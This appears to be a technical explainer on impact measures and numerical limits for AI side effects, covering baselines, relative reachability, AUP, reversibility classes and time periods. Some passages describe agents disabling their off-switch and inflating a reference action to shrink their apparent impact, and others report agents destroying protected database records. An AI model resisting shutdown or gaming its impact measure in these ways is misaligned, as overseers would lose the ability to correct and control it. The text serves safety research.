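# Setting numerical limits on the side effects of AI systems

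## Side effects, lost options and pass-fail limits

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an AI system causes but that its task did not require. A robot carrying a box across a room may knock over a vase that stands on the shortest path. A program removing a computer virus may delete files it could have spared. Researchers have proposed several formulas, known as impact measures, that score each action or plan by how much it changes what people or the system itself can still reach or achieve. Turning such a measure into a pass-fail rule also requires a limit that the score may not exceed, and choosing that limit is a separate problem from choosing the formula.

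The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. A designer who foresees that the robot might break the vase can subtract reward for breaking it. But the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every disruption in advance. An objective that covers only moving the box gives no weight to the rest of the room, so the robot will accept a large disruption there for a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalizing change to the environment in general, or giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact, which is what a limit on side effects does.

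Concern about side effects has since spread from simulated robots to language models that operate software. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied these models' side effects during evaluation, for instance by replacing real tools with a language model that imitates them, which reveals risky actions without real consequences. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to price the risk of such agents' actions, counts payments, database writes, emails and code deployments as actions with side effects. To qualify, an action must change a designated outside system in a way that doing nothing would not, and the agent must be unable to undo the change freely and at once.

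Many side effects matter because they take options away. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same room, and it cannot put flowers in a broken vase. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, consider mistakes by the designers. Designers who notice that they gave a factory robot the wrong reward can correct it, but this is too late if the robot has already wrecked the equipment. Option loss here means a fall in what can still be reached or achieved after an action, compared with a baseline.

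### States, actions and values

The main measures share one mathematical setting, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each step, and a discount γ between 0 and 1. For a robot that has to clear a storeroom, a state records the positions of the robot and every box, and the condition of the floor. An action moves the robot a step or pushes a box. The robot earns reward as it frees floor space, and each step of delay multiplies that reward by γ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state.

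Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Every reward function has its own Q. For a robot beside the door, Q is high if the goal is to leave the room and lower if the goal is to reach the far shelf. If the robot then blocks the aisle with a crate, Q for the shelf goal drops further, and the size of that drop measures the lost option. Most definitions also assume a "no-op", written ∅, an action with the same effect as switching the robot off for one step.

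### Compared with what?

An impact measure compares the result with a baseline, which is usually the agent doing nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the side-effects literature uses this baseline to measure impact, not as a standard of good performance.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the room as it was when the robot began. But using it penalizes the robot for everything that has happened since, including what other people did. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built a gridworld (a small simulated board of squares) in which a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so agents penalized for any options lost relative to the starting state took it off the belt, although they could have reached their goal in the same number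 of steps without touching it.

The inaction baseline compares the room with how it would be now had the robot done nothing since the start. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) used a similar baseline, the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. Under the inaction baseline, the agent is no longer penalized for the customer's meal. But it behaved oddly in another of the 2018 gridworlds, where it earned its reward by lifting a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. Under several versions of the penalty, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

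Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. It compares each action with doing nothing for that step, so the agent is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it. This comparison can miss delayed effects. If the robot drops a vase from a tall building, the broken vase is already part of the baseline by the time it hits the ground. The usual remedy is to simulate what would happen after the action and after inaction, with the agent idle from then on, and compare the outcomes. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues showed that this remedy can leave the agent with no reason to prevent delayed effects of its own actions. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards, so it has no reason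 to close it. They went back to running the baseline from the start of the episode.

This argument is unresolved. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found both inaction baselines unsatisfactory, since one permits both harmful and useful undoing and the other discourages both. They add that doing nothing can be disastrous, as when a car on a highway crashes because its controller stops acting. Almost anything the controller does will seem mild when the baseline is a crash.

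The choice of baseline matters even in a storeroom, where a robot that stands still leaves the boxes where they are. If a driver delivers ten boxes during the job and they block the aisle, the starting-state baseline counts the blocked aisle as a side effect of the robot, and the inaction baseline does not. A limit that is easy to meet under one baseline may be impossible to meet under the other, so anyone who states a limit has to state the baseline too.

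### Three measures of lost options

Relative reachability, the measure from the 2018 paper, tracks how much harder it has become to get to other states. Let Reach(x, i) be the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps that the best policy needs to get from state x to state i. It equals 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never arrive. With s as the current state, s′ as the baseline state and |S| as the number of states, the measure is

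d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) · Σᵢ max(Reach(s′, i) − Reach(s, i), 0)

where i runs over all states. Suppose the storeroom had only ten possible arrangements, all within reach at the baseline, and ignore delay by setting γ to 1. A robot that jams a crate into a corner and so rules out four of them scores 0.4. An older approach checked only whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state, and it gave the maximum score to any irreversible act, whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred. The price of the finer scale is computation. The exact formula needs the reachability of every state from every other, which Krakovna and colleagues considered intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld.

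Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function and so its own Q, and adds up how far an action shifts them all:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Turner and colleagues then divide by a scaling term, since the size of the Q-values is otherwise arbitrary. The auxiliary goals need not include the one the designer cares about. In their gridworlds, five random goals were enough. The vertical bars mean that gains in the agent's ability to achieve these goals count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains with shutdown in mind, because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to achieve nearly every goal, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalize this.

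The future-task measure of 2020 starts from a bonus instead of a penalty. The agent earns extra reward for remaining able to do a task that nobody has named yet, which a distribution F draws from all possible goal states. In a world without chance the bonus is

Bonus(s, s′) = β · D · Σᵢ F(i) · γ^max(nᵢ, n′ᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of steps to goal i from the current state, n′ᵢ the number from the baseline state, β the importance of future tasks, and D a factor equal to 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before it. Taking the larger of the two step counts means that the agent gets no credit for keeping open a goal that would have been lost anyway. Without that device it would have a reason to snatch food from a person in order to preserve future tasks that involve the food. Say a goal lies 10 steps from the baseline and 14 from where the robot has left things. With γ = 0.9 its contribution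 falls from 0.35 to 0.23. That shortfall of 0.12 is exactly what relative reachability would record for the same goal, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that the two measures create the same incentives in the deterministic case.

All three formulas count options without judging how good or bad they are. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose AI controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller may pick the reaction with the least waste even if that waste is toxic and the alternative would release only oxygen. Another difficulty is deciding whose options to count. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) notes that relative reachability is based on the state space and AUP on the agent's own abilities. A bystander can lose influence over what happens while every state stays reachable through somebody else's actions, and a reachability measure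 would then show no change. A limit on any of these numbers therefore restricts the amount of option loss, but not how bad the loss is or whom it affects.

### A limit or a penalty

Suppose someone has chosen a measure of impact for the storeroom, and its unit is the impact of moving one box. The robot has four plans. A plan's value is how well it does the stated task, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Plan | Value | Impact |
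|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Careful: carry the boxes out one by one | 0.6 | 2 |
| Fast: drag them out and scuff the floor | 0.8 | 5 |
| Drastic: clear everything and wreck the room | 1.0 | 40 |

The drastic plan has the highest value because the stated task mentions only free floor space. There are two ways to use the impact column against it:

- Limit: choose the plan with the highest value among those with impact ≤ R.
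- Penalty: choose the plan with the highest value − impact/R.

In the penalty version, 1/R is the penalty weight, which most papers write as λ. Armstrong and Levinstein, Krakovna and colleagues, and Turner and colleagues all used penalties. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues justified this choice by arguing that a constraint never to make the starting state unreachable would forbid making an omelette, however much anyone wanted one, because it requires breaking eggs. This objection holds for a yes-or-no condition but is weaker against a limit on a graded measure, which can allow for the broken eggs if it is set high enough. Another advantage of penalties is that they give the agent a reason to reduce impact at every level. Under a limit of 10, the robot takes the fast plan and scuffs the floor, because impact below the limit carries no penalty.

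With a penalty, R is no longer the amount of impact the designer will accept. If R is 200, the fast plan scores 0.8 − 5/200 = 0.775 and the drastic plan scores 1.0 − 40/200 = 0.8, so the robot chooses the drastic plan and wrecks the room. A designer couldn't predict this from the value of R alone. Lindner and colleagues describe λ as the multiplier on an implied constraint, so a designer who fixes λ commits to some level of impact but has to work out or observe what it is. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that this search could be dangerous, because a designer who gradually lowers the weight might go from an AI that does nothing to one that does harm in a single step.

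The effect of a penalty also depends on the size of the reward. At R = 20 the drastic plan scores −1, the worst of the four. If a designer multiplied every value in the table by ten for unrelated reasons, it would score 8 and beat the fast plan's 7.75. A limit of 20 excludes the drastic plan in both cases. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) examined the general case using a small simulated world where a network can fetch water for thirsty people or pursue its own reward. A veto on unacceptable actions held however large that reward grew. A fixed penalty can do the same only if the agent's own values are bounded and the penalty is large enough.

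Some plans will also never be chosen under a penalty, whatever its weight. If the table had a fifth plan, with value 0.65 and impact 4, the robot would choose it under a limit of 4, but under the penalty some other plan would score higher at every value of R. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that this happens wherever the trade-off between objective and constraint is non-convex, which is common in deep learning. They also report that a search over penalty weights needed seven full training runs to produce a neural network in which half the parameters are zero, while a method that worked with the constraint directly needed one. They grant that penalties suit soft preferences, and that a constraint satisfied on training data may fail on new data. But a stated level is a true-or-false claim about the system, which people can check, report and contest.

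A verifier is a procedure that checks against a model of the world whether a system meets a stated requirement. It needs a requirement that a plan either meets or fails, such as "impact stays at or below 5." By contrast, "the robot maximizes value minus impact divided by 20" describes how the robot chooses, and a robot could satisfy it perfectly while wrecking any room where the value gained exceeded the penalty. The two approaches can be combined. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps an AUP-style penalty but adjusts its weight during operation to guarantee a stated rate of violations.

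### The limit as part of a safety specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known proposal for building AI systems around such checks, a framework with three components. A world model predicts mathematically how the system's outputs will affect its surroundings, including how uncertain those predictions are. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally a proof, otherwise a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. In the storeroom, the world model would cover what happens to the boxes and floor when the robot pushes, the specification would define which changes people will tolerate, and the verifier would check the robot's policy before anyone let the robot in.

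The impact limit is part of the specification. In the formal definition, a specification gives each combination of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the system qualifies if the verifier's result lies in a "permissible set". For an impact limit, the number could be the probability that the policy keeps measured impact at or below R, and the permissible set could run from, for example, 0.999 to 1. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that the pressure to optimize can stop. A limit makes this possible because a robot whose impact is already under R gains nothing by reducing it further.

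Both R and the 0.999 have to come from outside the verifier. The glossary of the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities, distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). A proof that the robot's impact never exceeds 39 would complete the verification but would not show that 39 was a sensible limit. Measured impact is also only a proxy for harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that proxies which track harm well in ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once a capable system optimizes against them.

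The table shows that, in the storeroom, a limit below 2 only lets the robot stand still, while a limit of 40 lets it wreck the room. Limits of 3 and 39 both let it do the job and forbid the drastic plan. Few people would approve 39, because if the robot underestimated the damage by just one box in forty, the plan would be allowed. It is less clear whether they would accept 3, 10 or 20, or how they could justify their choice to someone who preferred a different number.

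## What the number counts: units, time periods and ways of adding up

The storeroom limits of 3, 10 and 20 were all numbers of moved boxes. That unit suits a room full of boxes, but an agent that handles files, payments and messages needs a more general one. Researchers have tried at least five kinds of unit, and a limit provides a different assurance with each.

| Unit | What a limit of R promises | What can move the number while the harm stays the same |
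|---|---|---|
| Value difference | The agent's ability to achieve the listed goals shifts by at most R in total | The list of goals, the size of their rewards, the discount |
| Share of states | At most a fraction R of all states drop out of reach | How finely the model divides states |
| Share of future tasks | A task drawn at random becomes impossible with probability at most R | The distribution of tasks, the discount |
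| Reversibility class | No action is harder to undo than class R | Who does the rating and which effects they include |
| Share of runs with permanent loss | At most a fraction R of runs end in a loss that recovery cannot repair | The test tasks, the list of protected items |

### Values, states and future tasks

The raw AUP score adds up differences between Q-values. A score of 5 has no everyday meaning, and the score grows if the designer lists more goals or doubles their rewards, so Turner and colleagues rescaled it. The score also depends on how far ahead the comparison extends. Turner and colleagues describe a case where the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the agent is shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Staying on forever has a value of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their usual γ of 0.996. Yet disabling the switch on the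 first step scores only 1, because an agent that waits one step can still disable it on the second. Comparing the same act with shutdown gives 250.

A low discount factor γ also leads to a large penalty for ordinary movement, because the Q-values then mostly reflect the agent's immediate surroundings. In a gridworld where the agent had to get past a crate without trapping it in a corner, a γ of about 0.996 worked best. A limit in these units also can't be read as an accident rate, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* notes that the original AUP gives no guarantee about how often violations occur.

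A share of states is easier to interpret. Without discounting, a relative reachability of 0.4 means that 40% of all states can no longer be reached. But the share depends on how the world is divided into states. Suppose the model of the storeroom lists a vase as either intact or broken. Breaking it rules out the half of the states in which the vase is intact, and scores 0.5. If the model also records which of nine shelves an intact vase stands on, but has only one entry for a broken vase, the same accident rules out nine states in ten and scores 0.9.

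The share also levels off near 1 as damage grows. If each vase is either intact or broken, every breakage halves the number of states still reachable. One broken vase scores 0.5, two score 0.75 and ten score 0.999. A limit of 0.8 would allow two broken vases, and a limit of 0.9999 would allow thirteen. The measure distinguishes one broken vase from a hundred, but after the first few breakages the score changes mostly in the later decimal places.

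Krakovna and colleagues (2018) suggested giving more weight to the states that people value, with the weights learned from human feedback. Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, rejected world states as the basis for a measure in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019). Attainable utility preservation (AUP) tracks goals instead, so it doesn't depend on how states are divided, but it does depend on which goals the designer lists.

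Counting only how many options remain would be worse still. Empowerment, an older measure, captures how much control an agent's actions give it over future states. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase and the vase breaks, the agent's empowerment could stay the same, because it has lost one option and gained another. Relative reachability measures the loss for each state separately, so a gain elsewhere cannot cancel it.

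The future-task measure turns the share of states into a probability. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues gave every possible goal state the same chance of becoming the next task, so their numbers also depend on how the model divides states. They suggested that future work could learn the distribution of tasks from people. Their experiments estimated the bonus from a sample of ten tasks. That was enough for training, but a sample that small has a 90% chance of missing a loss that affects one task in a hundred, so a pass-fail check would need a much larger one.

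Discounting also combines delay and permanent loss in a single number. An action that puts every goal ten steps further away makes nothing impossible, but it cuts each goal's contribution by about 10% at γ = 0.99 and about 40% at γ = 0.95. Krakovna and colleagues used 0.99 for their exact agents and 0.95 for their approximate ones. Under a 20% limit, the action would be allowed at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.95. At γ = 1, only irreversible losses count.

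### Classes of reversibility

Nobody can list the states of an office network, so some researchers rate actions by how hard they are to undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, define five Reversibility Classes:

- R0: the action changes nothing outside the agent.
- R1: the agent can restore the earlier state exactly from a saved record, and no outsider has seen the change.
- R2: a known further step, at a bounded cost, leads to a result that people accept as equivalent.
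- R3: recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort. Changes to access rights and credentials belong here.
- R4: nothing can take the action back, as when an agent sends private data to a stranger.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to tools. The resulting registry puts 333 tools in R0, 115 in R4 and only 88 in between. By default, the software asks a person for approval from R2 upward and leaves R0 and R1 to existing permissions. A limit at R1 is therefore meant to ensure that any change the agent makes without asking is one it can undo. It does not cap how much the agent changes. They also warn that even a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

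The classes rank actions by how hard they are to undo, but they don't measure how much harder one class is than another. Nothing in the definitions makes R4 twice as hard to undo as R2, and no number of R1 file edits adds up to one leaked password. Averages are therefore unreliable, because they depend on which numbers are assigned to the classes. Suppose one plan contains an R1 and an R4 action, and another contains two R3 actions. If the classes count as 1 to 4, the first plan averages 2.5 and the second averages 3, so the first looks milder. If R4 counts as 10 instead, which the definitions equally allow, the first plan averages 5.5 and looks worse. A rule can safely be based on the highest class in a plan, or on a separate count for each class, such as "no R4 and at most three R2 actions per day". Waghmare and Sufi suggest something similar for R2 actions, for which a person can approve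 a budget in advance. POLAR, another recent system, instead computes a numerical reversibility score and rejects calls that score below a threshold.

Ratings also vary with the rater. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools with AI help and rated 148 of them. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for 6. The disagreement was greatest where it affects approvals. Sufi kept only one of the registry's 31 R1 tools in R1 and moved the other 30 to R2 or above. Across the whole sample, 36 tools moved up across the approval line and 2 moved down. Some differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could carry out the recovery. The review was not an independent test, since Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the ratings in batches proposed by an AI. It still shows that two people who accept the same definitions can interpret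 a limit at R1 very differently.

The same tool can also belong in different classes in different circumstances. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. When the text was in a richer editor, reopening the tab didn't restore it in any of the three browsers. Undoing an action can also do damage. In tests where a colleague had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the agent's saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. A check that only compared the file with its starting state would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

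### Runs that end in permanent loss

The fifth unit is the damage that remains at the end of a run. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small language models free access to a made-up online shop built in nine database systems. The tasks contained traps, such as freeing disk space or clearing out test data stored next to real data. Every fiftieth record was a protected marker. A run counted as a failure if the agent destroyed or altered a marker beyond what the task called for and the database's own recovery features could not restore it.

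In this set-up, only Cassandra and ClickHouse had built-in ways to undo a mistake without preparation. After computing their first results, Kaya and colleagues therefore replayed the runs that had ended in losses on these two systems and tried to recover the data. On Cassandra, agents destroyed markers in 62 of 432 runs (14.4%), but the figure fell to zero after this recovery drill because Cassandra saves a snapshot before it drops or empties a table. On ClickHouse, the rate fell from 15.7% to 3.9%. However, the drill ran seconds after each mistake, and ClickHouse by default lets people restore a dropped table for only 480 seconds, so a loss noticed the next morning would be permanent.

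The definition of a loss mattered just as much. On MySQL, 66 of 432 runs (15.3%) ended in permanent loss. When Kaya and colleagues later counted only original rows, the number fell to 31 (7.2%). In the other 35 runs, the agent lost only a backup copy of the orders table. One task told it to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. An operator may depend on that backup, so both counts are defensible, but under a 10% limit MySQL would fail on the first count and pass on the second.

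The choice of count also changes how effective a safeguard appears. Restricting the agent's database permissions cut MySQL's rate from 15.3% to 6.9% on the first count, but only from 7.2% to 6.7% on the second. The restrictions mostly stopped agents from dropping the backup, but agents could still delete ordinary rows.

Smaller details of the scoring also change the figure. One ClickHouse run counted as a loss because the agent had renamed a table, even though every row was intact. Deletions that missed all the markers did not count. A broader measure that included them found damage to the real data in 698 of 7,344 runs, compared with 612 using the markers alone. The rate also depends on the mix of tasks. The clean-up task with the incomplete list lost markers in more than 80% of runs on MySQL, PostgreSQL and SQLite, so a tester could lower the rate by including fewer tasks like it.

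Recording only whether a run caused harm leaves out how much harm it caused and what kind. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examined 143 runs in which an agent tried to recover after its action had partly gone through. Thirty of them (21%) ended in harm: 20 duplicated actions, 4 destructive ones and 6 that were simply wrong. In three cases the agent emptied a shopping cart that had existed before the run. A limit on the overall rate of harm would count each of those cases the same as a comment posted twice.

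Counting only the effects that remain at the end leaves out harm that was later repaired. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) therefore keeps separate counts of the effects an agent ever caused and those still standing when the run ends. If an agent charges a hundred customers twice and refunds the extra payments, the first count includes all hundred duplicates and the second includes none. The distinction also matters for AI systems that change themselves. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) points out that switching back to an earlier version of a model does not take back answers already given to users.

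That study also ran the same agent twice without changing it. The "blast radius", a score for how far a change alters outcomes, was 0.08 because the agent and its simulated user both behave randomly. A limit of 0.05 would therefore fail an unchanged agent. Few other measurements exist from which to set such limits. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found 27 relevant works, none of which reported how often recovery succeeds, how much is lost or what it costs.

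### Actions, episodes and lifetimes

A limit also needs a time period, because small losses add up. Suppose each action may remove at most 1% of what is attainable at that moment. An agent that removes the full 1% with every action stays within the limit, but half of what was attainable at the start is gone after 69 actions, and only about 37% (0.99^100) is left after 100. To keep 90% after 100 actions, the limit per action would have to be about 0.105% (1 − 0.9^(1/100)), and for 1,000 actions about a tenth of that. Choosing a sensible limit per action therefore requires some idea of how many actions there will be.

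A stepwise baseline cannot detect this drift, because it compares each action with doing nothing in the situation that earlier actions have left. Only about 37% of the original options remain before the hundredth action, yet that action still counts as a loss of just 1%. Comparing with inaction since the start of the episode would show the full loss of 63%, but it would also bring back the incentive to undo useful work. The losses could instead be added up step by step, though the total then depends on the unit. The hundred losses add up to 100% if each is measured as a fraction of what is attainable at that moment, even though 37% of the original options remain, and to 63% if each is measured as a fraction of the starting level.

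Turner's first version of AUP, from 2018, kept a running total of impact. It gave the agent a budget of N units for an "epoch", a fixed period much longer than any plan, such as a hundred years. At each step the agent looked for the best plan for the rest of the epoch, counting both the plan's value and its penalties. This calculation alone would leave out the penalties for past actions. If pressing a button might pay off, the agent might never plan a long series of presses, but after each failure it would make a new plan and press again, indefinitely. Turner therefore added the penalties for earlier actions to the penalty for every new plan that involved doing something. Since the total adds up absolute changes, no later action can lower it. The penalty works as a limit because a plan's value lies between 0 and 1, so any action that would take the total above the budget scores worse than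 doing nothing.

The total returns to zero when a new epoch begins, so the agent can use its whole budget again. With an epoch of one day instead of a hundred years, the same N would allow 36,500 times as much impact over the century. Dividing the same behaviour into finer steps could also raise the total without any extra effect on the world, a weakness of summing over steps that Turner later acknowledged.

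Steps that look harmless individually can cause harm in combination. Reading a private document changes nothing, and sending a message may be routine, but doing one after the other can leak the document. Waghmare and Sufi's software can track a session so that, once the agent has read data, any action that could send data out counts as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recordings of earlier agent runs and found 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. The session rule would have required approval for all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have caught 18. The session rule caught the other 11 only because it treated visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. It also led to nine more approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

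It can be unclear when an episode ends. In some of Li's tests, a request that appeared to have failed took effect up to two hours later. Li let such requests finish before scoring, but a check made when the agent reported that it was done would have missed their effects.

Even a low rate of permanent loss adds up over a system's lifetime. If each run has a 1% chance of causing one, and the runs are independent, 100 runs have a 63% chance of causing at least one. But real runs are not independent. When Kaya and colleagues repeated a task with different random seeds, the result was the same in 94% to 96% of cases. If losses are concentrated in certain tasks, an operator whose work resembles those tasks would see far more losses than the average suggests, and one whose work doesn't might see none.

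### Sum, mean and worst case

In a 2019 revision of their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues showed that their measure and AUP are both cases of one formula,

d(s, s′) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

where x runs over the states or goals that the designer tracks, Vₓ is how attainable each one is, and f determines whether gains count as well as losses. With every weight wₓ equal to 1, the result is a sum, as in the AUP penalty. With wₓ equal to one divided by the number of items, it is a mean, as in relative reachability. A worst-case measure would take the largest single term instead of adding them up.

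Suppose the designer of the storeroom robot tracks ten goals. In one accident the robot blocks the fire exit, so one goal loses 0.9 and the others lose nothing. In another it spills glue on the floor, and each of the ten goals loses 0.1. The table also shows what happens if somebody adds 90 goals about the car park outside, which the robot cannot affect.

| Accident | Sum | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
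| Blocked exit, 10 goals | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Glue on the floor, 10 goals | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Blocked exit, 100 goals | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| Glue on the floor, 100 goals | 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.1 |

The glue is slightly worse by sum or mean, but the blocked exit is nine times worse by worst case, and most people would probably agree that it is the more serious accident. A limit of 0.05 on the mean forbids both accidents with the short list and allows both with the long one. Padding the list this way doesn't change the sum, but listing the exit ten times in slightly different words increases it. Neither changes the worst case, and a limit on the worst case is easy to understand because it means that no listed goal loses more than R.

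If only the largest loss counts, one trivial goal can block everything. If the list includes leaving a certain box where it stands, the robot may never move that box. Relative reachability, which tracks every state, has this problem. Without discounting or randomness, each state is either reachable or not. The largest loss is 0 if the agent can get back to the baseline state, because it can then reach everything that was reachable from there. Otherwise the baseline state itself is lost, and the largest loss is 1. Replacing the mean with the worst case therefore turns relative reachability back into the older yes-or-no test of whether the agent can return. Krakovna and colleagues tried that test in a gridworld where the agent had to push a box aside to reach its goal. Every way of pushing the box was irreversible and received the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shortest route and jammed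 the box into a corner.

A worst-case limit therefore needs a short list of protected goals, such as keeping the fire exit clear, and somebody has to decide whose goals to include. A designer could also set two limits, one on the worst loss to any protected goal and another on the mean loss over a broader list. The blocked exit would exceed the first limit. The glue would exceed the second, though it does too little damage to any single goal to exceed a worst-case limit of, say, 0.2.

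## Normalizing impact against a reference action

The storeroom limits used one moved box as their unit, so the careful plan scored 2 and the drastic plan 40. A raw AUP score has no such unit, because the Q-values that go into it have no natural size. Suppose one auxiliary goal is a clear aisle, and the designer gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the aisle is clear. A reward of 10 per step would describe the same goal, since the same behaviour earns the most of it. Adding a constant to every reward wouldn't change the best behaviour either. Turner and colleagues write the general case as R′ = cR + b, where c is any positive number. The Q-values then become

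Q′ = c · Q + b/(1 − γ)

The last term is the discounted value of receiving b on every step forever. The penalty is a difference between two Q-values, so b cancels but c remains. A designer who uses rewards of 10 instead of 1 makes every penalty ten times larger, so a limit of 5 becomes ten times stricter even though the goals are the same.

The remedy is to divide the penalty by a number that scales with it. One candidate is the penalty of a reference action, which is mild and has well-understood effects. A limit of 5 then means at most five times the impact of that action, which people can picture and argue about.

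### One paperclip as the unit

Turner's 2018 version of AUP, with its budget of N units, took its unit from such an action. The construction works as follows:

1. People build a small device that makes one paperclip, using a tiny amount of energy, whenever the agent sends it a signal.
2. At every time step, the agent estimates what penalty it would incur by sending the signal. Turner calls this number ImpactUnit. The agent needs only the estimate and doesn't have to make the paperclip.
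3. People choose a whole number N, the budget.
4. The agent scores each plan by its value for the main goal, minus the plan's total penalty measured in budgets:

Score = u − Σ Penalty / (N · ImpactUnit)

Here u lies between 0 and 1, so any single action whose impact exceeds N units scores worse than doing nothing. People can start with a small N and raise it, which has risks that a later section covers.

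Two further rules protect the unit. An agent could make all its other actions look milder by increasing the impact of the reference action. For example, the storeroom robot could lean a stack of boxes against the reference box, so that moving it would bring down the whole stack. Turner's first rule therefore gives any action that the agent expects to raise ImpactUnit a penalty of 1.01 budgets, slightly more than any plan can earn.

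The second rule guards against unforeseen large effects of the paperclip device. Turner suggested estimating the impact of 50 similar actions and taking the smallest value above zero as the unit. The agent would also keep the smallest non-zero unit it had ever calculated. The unit only needs to be at most the impact of one paperclip. Since the unit can only fall, the raw impact that N units allow can never grow during the agent's life.

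Dividing by a unit does not correct for the splitting of actions into finer steps, because the reference action remains a single step.

### Paint, a closet and an off-switch

Turner illustrated the calculation with a small gridworld. The agent can do nothing, knock over a bucket, which paints the square next to it, or enter a closet through a one-way door. Its main goal is for the square to be painted. It also tracks four auxiliary goals: the square being painted, the square being unpainted, the agent being in the closet, and the agent being outside it. Each goal counts as 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 otherwise, and the penalty is the average change across the four. Turner set ImpactUnit to 0.5 and N to 1.

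| Action | Goals lost | Penalty | Penalty in units | Value for main goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paint | Unpainted square | 1/4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Enter the closet | Painted square, being outside | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The agent paints the square and then stops. Entering the closet incurs twice the penalty because the agent can then neither leave nor reach the bucket.

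The result depends on the unit. If ImpactUnit were 0.25, painting would score 0, the same as doing nothing. At 0.2, painting would score −0.25, and the agent would stand still. Unlike the score, a pure pass-fail limit of one unit would permit both painting and entering the closet. The agent would stay out of the closet only because it gains nothing by going in.

In the second example, the agent stands in the leftmost of three squares, and its auxiliary goals are to be in the left, middle or right square. A human can switch it off, after which it can achieve none of these goals. The agent expects with 95% probability that the human will try to do so. Disabling the switch would raise the attainable value of each goal by 0.95 compared with doing nothing, so the average penalty would be 0.95, or 1.9 units, which exceeds the budget of 1. Even if disabling the switch were the only way to get the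 full value of 1 for the main goal, the plan would score −0.9 at best. If the agent switched itself off, it would incur 0.1 units, because it would lose the 5% chance that the human would have left it running.

This protection depends on the size of the budget and the agent's own forecast of being shut down, neither of which measures how bad it is to disable an off-switch. With a budget of 2 instead of 1, the same act would use 95% of the budget, so the penalty alone would no longer rule it out. If the agent puts the probability of shutdown at 0.1%, the penalty for disabling the switch is 0.002 units. Turner considered this case for an agent that is already in its preferred square. That agent has no reason to touch the switch, and once it sees the human preparing to use it, the forecast rises to near certainty and the penalty returns to about 1.9 units. But an agent that had something to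 gain by disabling the switch early could do so with almost no penalty.

### Dividing by everything still attainable

In their 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues kept the penalty of a mild action as one possible denominator and added another, the total value that the agent could still attain after doing nothing for one step:

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

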